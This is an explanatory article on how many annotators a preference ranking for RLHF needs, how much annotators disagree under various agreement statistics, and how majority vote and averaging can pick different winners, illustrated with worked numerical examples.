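# How many annotators a preference ranking needs, and whether to combine their rankings by majority vote or by averaging

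## What a preference ranking is and what it is used for

A preference ranking is an ordering, from best to worst, of several answers that a language model wrote to the same prompt. People make these rankings, usually for pay. AI developers then train models on them, or use them to find out which of two models writes better answers. People often rank the same answers differently, so anyone who collects rankings has to decide how many people to ask about each prompt and how to combine their rankings into one.

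The texts are called outputs, and the people who judge them are called annotators. There are *N* prompts, each with *n* outputs and a panel of *m* annotators.

### From one prompt to a trained model

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old, and a model writes four outputs, A, B, C and D. An annotator ranks them B, A, D, C, from best to worst. That ranking contains six judgments about pairs: B over A, B over D, B over C, A over D, A over C, and D over C. In general, a ranking of *n* outputs contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine outputs give 36 and ten give 45.

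Most such comparisons go into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and it needs a number, the reward, for every attempt. Usually a designer writes the rule that computes the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as learning from human feedback instead. This is done because for many tasks, such as explaining the tides well, nobody can write a good rule. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on the annotators' comparisons. It gives any output a single score, so it can score any number of new outputs that no annotator sees. Developers then adjust the language model until its outputs score well.

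The usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of example answers written by people, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a comparison is only relative. The order B, A, D, C doesn't show how much better B is than A, or whether B is any good. Even if all four explanations are wrong about the moon, the reward model will still learn to prefer B.

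The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, then, in the two equivalent forms that *Lecture 8* on Lambert's site sets out,

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A 1-point lead gives A a 73% chance, a 2-point lead 88%, and a 1-point deficit 27%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

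Training starts from the annotator's choices and adjusts the scores so that the formula makes those choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen output 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen output 1 point lower.

The same kind of judgment can also be used to test models, without a reward model. The tester compares outputs from different models and counts how often each model wins. For each of 150 prompts, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared an output from before a round of training with one from after it. Three people and four language models judged every pair without knowing which output was which, and a majority vote within each group decided the winner.

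### How OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT

Later work usually starts from the design used for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. A contractor saw between four and nine outputs for a prompt, graded each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the ties before training. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts.

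The researchers asked for a full order to collect comparisons faster, since ranking nine outputs in one sitting yields up to 36 of them. They first shuffled all the comparisons into one pool and trained the reward model on them one by one. After a single pass the model had overfitted, meaning it fit the outputs it was trained on too closely and did worse on new ones. Each of the *n* outputs in a ranking appears in *n* − 1 comparisons, so the model was adjusted up to *n* − 1 separate times on the same output, and this repetition caused the overfitting.

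The remedy was to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a single item, with one adjustment for the lot. For a prompt with *n* outputs the penalty becomes

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

where the term under the fraction line is the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Dividing by it keeps a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The overfitting went away. Computation fell too, because the reward model has to read each output only once: 9 readings for nine outputs, where the pooled method needed 36.

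The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine outputs are not independent, because they must all fit a single order and they all reflect one annotator's mood, knowledge and taste. Thirty-six free choices between two options have about 69 billion possible outcomes, but only 362,880 of them fit an order of nine outputs. Ranking a longer list gives more comparisons without adding a second annotator's judgment.

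Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost, which Ouyang and colleagues list as a limitation. They write that several labels per comparison could have shown where contractors disagree, and so where no single model is likely to suit all of them. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target even when it is known, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

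### What collection looks like in 2025 and 2026

Annotators now rarely rank long lists of outputs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, put the usual number of outputs at four or fewer, and many datasets now use two. Annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer one output, on a scale that runs from "much better" through "slightly better" to the same ratings in favor of the other output.

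Panel sizes vary more. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, three to five people judge each pair. MultiPref has four judgments on each pair, two from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref for training but kept only one of the four judgments, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". People in the field evidently still regard one annotator per comparison as normal. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge the same outputs for 2,582 prompts. Few studies combine many outputs with many annotators. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) does, but its annotators graded outputs separately and did not rank them.

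| Data | Outputs per prompt (*n*) | Annotators per prompt (*m*) | What each person gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 4 to 9 | mostly 1 | a full order, ties allowed |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 3 to 5 | a preference with its strength |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | a preference with its strength |
| Community Alignment | 4 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | one favourite |
| Artificial Hivemind (ratings) | 15 | 25 | a grade from 1 to 5 for each output |

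Preference data is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for it as a small one, so developers look for cheaper labels. Some come from a chatbot's ordinary users, who occasionally see two answers side by side and choose one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues for using these labels because users often know the subject of their own question better than a hired annotator does, though nobody trains them or checks their work.

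Most of the cheap labels come from other language models. For *TaP* (2025), several models compared every pair of the outputs selected for a prompt. The test set *LegalRewardBench* (2026) relies on automatic annotation, with a double-blind human check on 5% of its 1,331 pairs (about 67). For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the largest of these datasets, Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs, and models did all the labelling and filtering after that. In an experiment on the first round, though, filtering by people raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone.

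Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Error or difference of opinion

If eight of ten annotators rank output B first and two rank output C first, how to interpret the two who chose C depends on what the ranking is for.

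One aim is to recover an order that careful people would share. On this view, the two annotators missed that output C explains the tides by the wind, and with more time they would have agreed with the other eight. Disagreement is then error, and it makes sense to reduce it. To do so, Wang and colleagues recruit people with a relevant degree for science questions and keep only the three judgments on each pair that are closest together. If even those three are far apart, they discard the pair, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that somebody overlooked something. This may well make good training data, but the remaining judgments don't show how divided the annotators were.

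The other aim is to describe what a population prefers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that draws on faith, and others prefer a secular one. Neither group has overlooked anything, so the disagreement is itself the finding. OpenAI had this aim when it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four outputs per prompt, on questions where the ideal behaviour may be subjective. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company says that disagreements among participants reveal conflicts of values and cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone.

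The two aims call for different panels. For the first, the annotators' skill matters most, and adding annotators helps because their independent mistakes tend to cancel out. For the second, the panel must represent the right people, and skill can't make up for it if it doesn't. Adding annotators then gives a more precise estimate of how opinion is split, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement in a population that divides 60 to 40.

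Standard RLHF implicitly assumes the first aim. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that its methods treat people's judgments as noisy reflections of one true reward. If the annotators want different things, training still merges their wishes, but by a rule that nobody chose. The paper proposes replacing the single evaluator of each prompt with a jury and combining the jurors' rankings by an explicit rule.

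In practice, the two kinds of disagreement occur together. An explanation of the tides can be both wrong and chattier than some readers like. A person's own judgments can also change. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that preference surveys pick up a good deal of inconsistency along with real differences between people.

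### What it means to validate a ranking

For either aim, a panel's combined ranking is of little use if it depends on which people happened to be on the panel. From here on, validating a ranking means showing that a second panel of the same kind would produce nearly the same one.

A panel of "the same kind" has the same number of people, recruited in the same way and given the same outputs and instructions. Instructions matter because OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, so a training panel and a test panel could order the same outputs differently without either making an error. Validation guards against chance but not against bias that annotators share. If nearly everyone in the pool of annotators favours long answers, the second panel will too, and the ranking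 will pass validation despite the bias.

"Nearly the same" can mean three things.

- **A stable winner:** the second panel puts the same output first.
- **A stable full order:** the second panel puts every output in the same place.
- **Stable pairwise percentages:** for each pair, about the same share of the second panel prefers the same output.

Two panels can agree on the winner but not on the full order. If nine of the ten people on one panel prefer A to B, nine prefer A to C, and six prefer B to C, the majority order is A, B, C. If the figures for a second panel of ten are eight, nine and four, the order is A, C, B. Panels can also agree on the full order but differ in how many members hold each preference. If the second panel's figures were instead six, nine and nine, its order would also be A, B, C, but support for A over B would be 60% rather than 90%, and support for B over C would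 be 90% rather than 60%.

The percentages can hold steady while the other two tests fail. If 51% of one panel of 1,000 prefers A to B, and 49% of the next panel does, the percentage has moved only two points but the winner has changed.

A project may need a stable winner, a stable order or stable percentages, depending on how it uses the ranking. Choosing one answer to keep requires a stable winner. Checking whether an automated judge orders outputs as people do requires a stable order. The approach in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) requires stable percentages because its training target is the fraction of annotators who prefer each output. With three annotators, that fraction can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. With one annotator, as for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, a project can't check whether any of these is stable for a given prompt, because it has no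 second judgment of the same outputs.

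## How much annotators disagree when they rank many outputs

Researchers who have several people judge the same outputs report agreement using different statistics. The same panel can show low agreement on one statistic and fairly high agreement on another, so the published figures need converting to a common statistic before anyone can compare them.

### The measures, worked out for one panel

Suppose three annotators rank the four explanations of the tides.

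| | Order, best to worst | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C | Rank of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | B, A, D, C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Annotator 2 | B, D, A, C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Annotator 3 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of ranks | | 6 | 4 | 11 | 9 |

Percentage agreement is the share of output pairs that two annotators put in the same order. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs and differ only on A and D. Annotators 1 and 3 agree on four pairs, and annotators 2 and 3 on three. Overall, they agree in 12 of 18 comparisons, or 67%.

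Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of outputs that two annotators rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Here it is 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for the three pairs of annotators, or 0.33 on average. Without ties, tau is twice the share of pairs they agree on, minus one, so 73% agreement, which is typical in this field, is a tau of 0.46. People who rank outputs at random agree on half the pairs, which gives a tau of 0.

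Spearman's correlation uses the distance between ranks. If *d* is the difference between the ranks two annotators gave an output, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Annotators 1 and 2 differ by one place on A and by one on D, so the sum of squared differences is 2 and Spearman's correlation is 0.8. The other two correlations are 0.6 and 0, and the mean, *r*, is 0.47. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that Spearman's correlation penalizes large differences more heavily than tau does because it squares them. An output that one annotator ranks first and another ranks last adds nine times as much to the sum as an output they rank one place apart.

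Kendall's *W* describes the whole panel at once. If all three annotators had given the same order, the sums of ranks would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12. The actual sums, 4, 6, 9 and 11, are less spread out. *W* compares the two spreads:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where *S* is the sum of squared distances between the sums of ranks and their average. *S* is 29 here and would be 45 under perfect agreement, so *W* is 0.64. It is also tied to the mean Spearman correlation:

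$$W = \frac{1+(m-1)\,r}{m}$$

With *m* = 3 and *r* = 0.47 this again gives 0.64. *W* also depends on the size of the panel, so ten annotators with the same mean correlation would have a *W* of 0.52. Annotators who rank at random have a mean correlation of 0, and so an average *W* of 1/*m*, which is 0.33 for three people. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* instead describes a *W* of 0 as no agreement beyond chance. A safer way to find the chance level is to shuffle each person's ranking many times and recompute *W*, as *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) did with 500 shuffles.

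Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For rankings, disagreement means the squared difference between two ranks. This averages 1.33 for two annotators' ranks of the same output and 2.73 for any two ranks drawn from the table, so alpha is 1 − 1.33/2.73 = 0.51. For complete rankings, alpha is always slightly higher than the mean Spearman correlation. Researchers often prefer alpha because it also works when some judgments are missing.

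So the same three rankings give a tau of 0.33, a mean correlation of 0.47, an alpha of 0.51 and a *W* of 0.64.

### Published agreement rates

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people choose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the annotators they hired on 46% of the choices between summaries and 38% of the choices between passages meant to sound positive.

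With four options, guessing gives 25% agreement, so 60% here means more than 60% on a pair. The usual correction is

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, has this form, with chance estimated from how often each person uses each label. By this formula, 60% agreement on the best of four is 0.47, almost exactly the same as 73% agreement on pairs.

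A year later, the same group at OpenAI worked much more closely with its annotators. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), it wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. The annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons between two summaries. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test, so screening evidently wasn't necessary for agreement at this level.

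Recent figures vary more, partly because the tasks vary more. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four verdicts. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore give the same verdict 57% of the time. Annotators in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.47. That figure excludes a sixth annotator, whose verdicts matched the others' less often.

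Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two larger datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators preferred different outputs and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator considered one output significantly better and at least one considered the other significantly better.

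| Study | Judgment | Reported agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | best of four, researchers with each other | 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | best of four, researchers with hired annotators | 38% and 46% | 0.17 and 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | better of two summaries | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | better of two outputs | 72.6% and 77.3% | 0.45 and 0.55 |
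| *SocialArena* | one of four verdicts | 57% | 0.42 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | more persuasive of two arguments | 56% | 0.12 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | better of two, ties allowed | alpha | 0.47 |
| *Diverging Preferences*, on MultiPref | better of two, with strength | weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| *Diverging Preferences*, on HelpSteer2 | difference between two scores | weighted kappa | 0.39 |

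The last two rows use a version of kappa that gives more weight to disagreements between answers further apart on the scale, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. Even so, most of the figures lie between about 0.3 and 0.55, and there is no sign that agreement has improved since 2020.

Wang and colleagues report a much higher weighted kappa, 0.89, for the 40,476 samples of HelpSteer3-Preference. But they keep only the three closest judgments on each pair, and that step alone can raise agreement a great deal. If five people give a pair the scores 2, 2, 2, −1 and −3, for example, the three that are kept agree perfectly. Measuring how much people disagree therefore requires the figure from before filtering. For the previous dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several changes, one of which was to keep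 the three most similar of up to five annotations. *Diverging Preferences* put the discarded annotations back to get its figure of 0.39, although it measured agreement on preferences between outputs, not on the scores themselves.

The datasets with the largest panels don't report an overall agreement rate. *Artificial Hivemind* had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs and measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero if everyone gives the same verdict and highest if the verdicts are spread evenly over the options. Most pairs had high entropy, and for some the verdicts were spread almost evenly. The prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, so this level of disagreement is probably near the upper end for ordinary chatbot use.

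### Where disagreement comes from

The simplest cause of disagreement is that two outputs are about equally good. Researchers at OpenAI agreed with each other about 80% of the time when they compared a weaker model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when the summaries came from the same trained model. In *PROVE* (2026), where annotators ranked pictures and videos from which software had removed an object, *W* ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 and was lowest on a collection of easy removals, where the results looked much alike. *DREAM* (2026) traces its lowest values of *W*, 0.58, to two methods that used the same language model without any search and wrote nearly the same thing. Annotators easily distinguished both from a third method that could look things up.

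Disagreements between annotators are often mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of conflicting verdicts had one annotator calling a tie and the other choosing a side. When both annotators chose a side, their average kappa was 0.68. If a study forbids ties, many annotators who would have called one pick at random instead, and some of those picks count as outright disagreement.

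Unclear instructions are a second cause. Three annotators for *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) ranked sets of prompts by how real they seemed, with guidelines that listed cues to look for. Their *W* was 0.21, which is below the 0.33 that three people ranking at random would average. Ties affected 83% of the rankings, so the exact value means little. One annotator had noticed that some prompts were filled-in templates but decided that this didn't make them less real, which the instructions evidently didn't rule out.

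Even with good instructions, annotators have to weigh one quality against another. Stiennon and colleagues give an example with two summaries of a post by a Reddit user who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without a mother to come along. The first summary inaccurately says that the user doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The second is accurate but misses the point of the post. Four annotators preferred the first and three preferred the second. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion evidently removes most disagreement, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether people noticed something they had missed, settled on a common standard or gave in.

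Carelessness is harder to measure because a careless answer looks like any other. Attention checks catch some of it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments for failed checks, incomplete pairs or odd behaviour. Low agreement with the other annotators is a weaker sign of carelessness, since an annotator with unusual taste also disagrees with them.

Asking the same person the same question again helps more, because taste should hardly change in three days. In the repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one output much better chose it again 74% of the time (34 of 46), and people who had called it slightly better did so 59% of the time (17 of 29). The overall rate was 68%. Someone who has a settled preference on every pair but reports it correctly only 80% of the time would also repeat their answer 68% of the time, because both reports would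 be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and that same error rate would agree equally often, so agreement of around 70% does not by itself prove that people want different things. With so few repeated comparisons, though, the 68% could easily be off by ten points, and some of the mismatches may be changes to a tie.

*Diverging Preferences* provides the strongest evidence that annotators' tastes really differ. The researchers read pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged and recorded what the annotators seemed to disagree about, often more than one thing per pair.

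| What divided the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

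The researchers conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that individual preference, not annotator error, explains most of them. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second claims more than the method can show, because the two outputs don't reveal whether an annotator was paying attention. If one answer is long, the other is short and one annotator clicked at random, a reader would still attribute the disagreement to length. The researchers themselves agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The table does establish that most divergent pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about.

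Smaller studies also found low agreement. Li, Alshomary and Muresan (2024), in *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?*, had three annotators rank three explanations in each of 104 tasks. Tau was 0.42 for one pair of annotators but 0.167 for the panel. If the second figure is an average over all three pairs, the third annotator's average tau with the other two was about 0.04, which is close to chance. In their comments, annotators criticized one explanation as "a little too long" and praised another for asking a thought-provoking question.

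How much annotators' tastes appear to differ also depends on which outputs they see. Community Alignment (Zhang et al.) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using outputs written to express different values, and people in every country differed widely in which ones they preferred. But when four outputs were drawn from a language model in the usual way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security over self-expression. People who disagree about religion can't show it by ranking four secular answers. A ranking of near-identical outputs can therefore be very noisy and hide most of the difference in values.

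### What changes at about ten outputs

Annotators don't carefully compare all 45 pairs when they rank ten outputs. Someone who sorts systematically can rank them with 22 comparisons, and the order of the other 23 pairs follows if that person's preferences are consistent. If two annotators agreed on 73% of pairs, their rankings would conflict on about 12 of the 45.

Annotators tend to disagree most about outputs in the middle of the ranking. Suppose that ten outputs vary in quality like ten typical draws from a bell curve, that the Bradley–Terry formula describes how people choose, and that two annotators agree on 73% of all pairs. They will then agree about 99% of the time when comparing the best output with the worst, about 58% of the time on the top two, and about 52% of the time on the fifth and sixth, where chance alone would give 50%. Draws from a bell curve are closest together in the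 middle, so the gap in quality between fifth and sixth place is about half the gap between first and second. The pattern would be different for a set with one outstanding output, or with five good and five bad ones.

Ranking many outputs is also difficult because there is so much to read. An average output in HelpSteer3-Preference has 1,695 characters, so ten outputs contain about 2,800 words and take about 12 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. To compare the tenth output with the first, the annotator has to remember the first or go back to it.

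There is little direct evidence about lists of this length. The closest case is *From "Help" to Helpful* (Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026), in which five professional counsellors judged eleven subject lines for each of 23 emails. Ordering all eleven at once "proved cognitively overwhelming", so the counsellors first sorted them into good, fair and poor, then ranked within each group, usually three or four lines at a time. The subject lines were supposed to be no longer than six words, so ten full answers are very likely too many to order at once as well. But the study didn't measure how much agreement fell when the counsellors ordered all eleven at once.

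Order effects are even less well documented for long lists. An output may gain or lose from being read first or last. If every annotator sees the outputs in the same order, a shared bias towards the first one makes them agree more. Giving each annotator a different order, as in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, is better even though the same bias then lowers agreement, because it largely cancels out of the combined ranking.

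A project can also avoid long lists by giving each annotator a sample of pairs and computing a ranking from the choices. In the study of counter-narratives (texts that answer a disputed claim), five people each made 170 choices for every claim and criterion, and the researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. Each person saw a given text only two or three times, so the individual rankings were noisy, which lowers *W* even when people's underlying preferences agree.

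### Agreement under different formats

Annotators can compare two outputs at a time or score each one separately instead of ranking them. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons because people in early experiments found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently when scoring outputs.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured agreement among experts judging Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, scored 50 paintings per category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. They also compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on each quality. *W* was 0.795 for rankings computed from the pairwise choices and 0.697 for rankings computed from the scores. These values correspond to mean Spearman correlations between experts of 0.74 and 0.62. When the researchers randomly split the experts into two groups, the two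 groups' rankings correlated at 0.84 using pairwise choices and 0.76 using scores.

The comparison favours pairwise choice because each painting took part in about 24 comparisons but got only one score per expert. Zhao and colleagues report that pairwise choice kept its advantage when they equalized the number of judgments. The advantage appeared in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and tended to be largest on the most subjective qualities. However, these experts were comparing pictures, which takes seconds, while comparing two long answers about tax law takes longer.

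For text, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that scoring outputs separately and choosing between them can produce different preferences. They turned separate scores from 1 to 7 into preferences (a 5 beats a 4, and equal scores are a tie) and compared them with direct choices between the same outputs. The two conflicted in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would conflict 67% of the time, so scores predicted choices only a little better than chance. Most of the conflicts involved outputs that people considered close in quality. People also tended to give higher scores to denser answers, but to prefer the more accurate answer when they saw two together.

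Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between people within each format. For direct choices, a fourth annotator matched the majority of three 62.7% of the time, counting a half match when only one side called a tie. For scores, the fourth annotator differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points, which is large given that about 80% of outputs scored above 4.

Neither study had people rank a long list in one sitting, so we can only infer how much they would disagree on a full ranking. Ranking shares the main advantage of pairwise choice, which is that people see the alternatives together and don't need to agree on what a 4 means. It loses some of that advantage as the list grows and annotators stop comparing every output with every other. For ten outputs, sorting into tiers before ranking, as the counsellors did, keeps most comparisons within small groups, but the first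 sort is rather coarse and decides the order of many pairs at once.

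## Majority vote and averaging, worked through on the same rankings

Most projects combine a panel's rankings by some form of majority vote or averaging. The two methods can produce different winners from the same rankings.

### Two meanings of "majority vote"

With two outputs, the winner is the one that more than half the panel prefers. With three or more, "majority vote" can mean either counting first places or holding a separate vote on each pair.

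*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) shows the difference with an example modelled on the 2016 US Republican primaries. 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump has the most first places, but only because Kasich and Rubio split the other 60%. Kasich wins both of his pairwise votes, since 60% of voters prefer him to Trump and 75% prefer him to Rubio.

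First places are an even worse guide when a small panel ranks a long list. Suppose two of five annotators rank D first, while the other three rank it last of ten and each have a different favourite. D has the most first places but loses all nine of its pairwise votes by 3 to 2. From here on, "majority vote" means a vote on each pair.

### The four procedures

Pairwise majority vote with the Copeland rule takes three steps.

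1. For each pair of outputs, count how many annotators rank each one above the other.
2. Give the output with more votes one point, or give each output half a point if the votes are equal.
3. Order the outputs by their points.

An output that wins all its pairwise votes is a Condorcet winner. There isn't always one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

To find the average rank, write down each output's position in every annotator's ranking, average the positions, and put the lowest average first. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, gives the same order. With *n* outputs, each annotator's first choice gets *n* − 1 points, the second gets *n* − 2, and the last gets none. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) lists average rank and the Borda count as separate methods, but on complete rankings they can't disagree, since

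$$\text{average rank} = n - \frac{\text{Borda points}}{m}$$

*Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, points out that an output's Borda points also equal the total votes it receives in all its pairwise contests. So the same table of pairwise votes is enough for both Copeland's rule, which counts the contests an output wins, and Borda's, which counts the votes it receives.

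An output's median rank is the middle value when the ranks annotators gave it are sorted from best to worst. With five annotators, that is the third in the sorted list. Outputs with lower medians come first.

Averaging scores requires different data. Each annotator gives every output a number, for instance from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 100, and the output with the highest average wins.

### Ten outputs and five annotators

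Suppose five annotators rank ten outputs, A to J. Three rank them in alphabetical order, and the other two use the same order except that they put A last.

| Output | Rank from three annotators | Rank from two annotators | Pairwise votes won | Borda points | Average rank | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 9 | 27 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 8 | 42 | 1.6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 7 | 37 | 2.6 | 3 |
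| D | 4 | 3 | 6 | 32 | 3.6 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 27 | 4.6 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 4 | 22 | 5.6 | 6 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 6.6 | 7 |
| H | 8 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 7.6 | 8 |
| I | 9 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8.6 | 9 |
| J | 10 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9.6 | 10 |

A beats every other output 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner and comes first under Copeland's rule. By average rank, B wins easily and A ties with E for fourth. B loses to A 3 to 2 but beats each of the other eight 5 to 0, so it gets 42 of a possible 45 pairwise votes, compared with A's 27.

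Even if four of the five annotators ranked A first and only one ranked it last, A's average rank would be 2.8, which is worse than B's 1.8. With *n* outputs, an output is certain to have the best average rank only if more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of the panel rank it first. That is more than half the panel for two outputs and more than 90% for ten.

The median agrees with the majority here, but it doesn't always. If three annotators rank X first, third and fifth, and rank Y second, fourth and first, two of the three prefer X, but Y has the better median.

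A pairwise vote counts a 3 to 2 win the same as a 5 to 0 win, and a gap of one place the same as a gap of nine. The median depends only on the middle position, so A's median would still be 1 if the two dissenters had ranked it second. Average rank uses the distance between outputs but treats every place as an equal step in quality. That is doubtful, because outputs tend to be closest in quality in the middle of a list.

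### How the choice of outputs changes the winner

Deleting C to J from everyone's ranking doesn't change how any annotator orders A and B, so A still wins the vote by 3 to 2. But A's average rank is now 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so averaging also puts A first.

Putting back only one of the deleted outputs, C, makes B win again. The two dissenters now rank A third, which raises A's average to 1.8, while B's is 1.6. Each further output that the dissenters place between B and A adds 0.4 to A's average and doesn't change B's. The winner by averaging therefore depends on how many other outputs the ranking includes, even though none of them could win under either rule.

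This matters when the outputs come unevenly from different models. Suppose A is the only output from one model, and B to J are nine near-identical outputs from another. Three of five annotators prefer A to all nine, but averaging puts three of the nine ahead of it. The other two annotators rank A tenth, which looks harsh only because their one preference for the second model's output is repeated nine times.

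Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, call near-duplicates like these clones. They treat each test as a voter that ranks AI systems, and they want a ranking that doesn't change when someone adds a slightly altered copy of a system. Elo ratings, which come from chess and are now widely used for language models, don't meet this requirement. In one of their examples, system A beats system C 90% of the time, but once the comparison includes ten copies of a third system, the ratings predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

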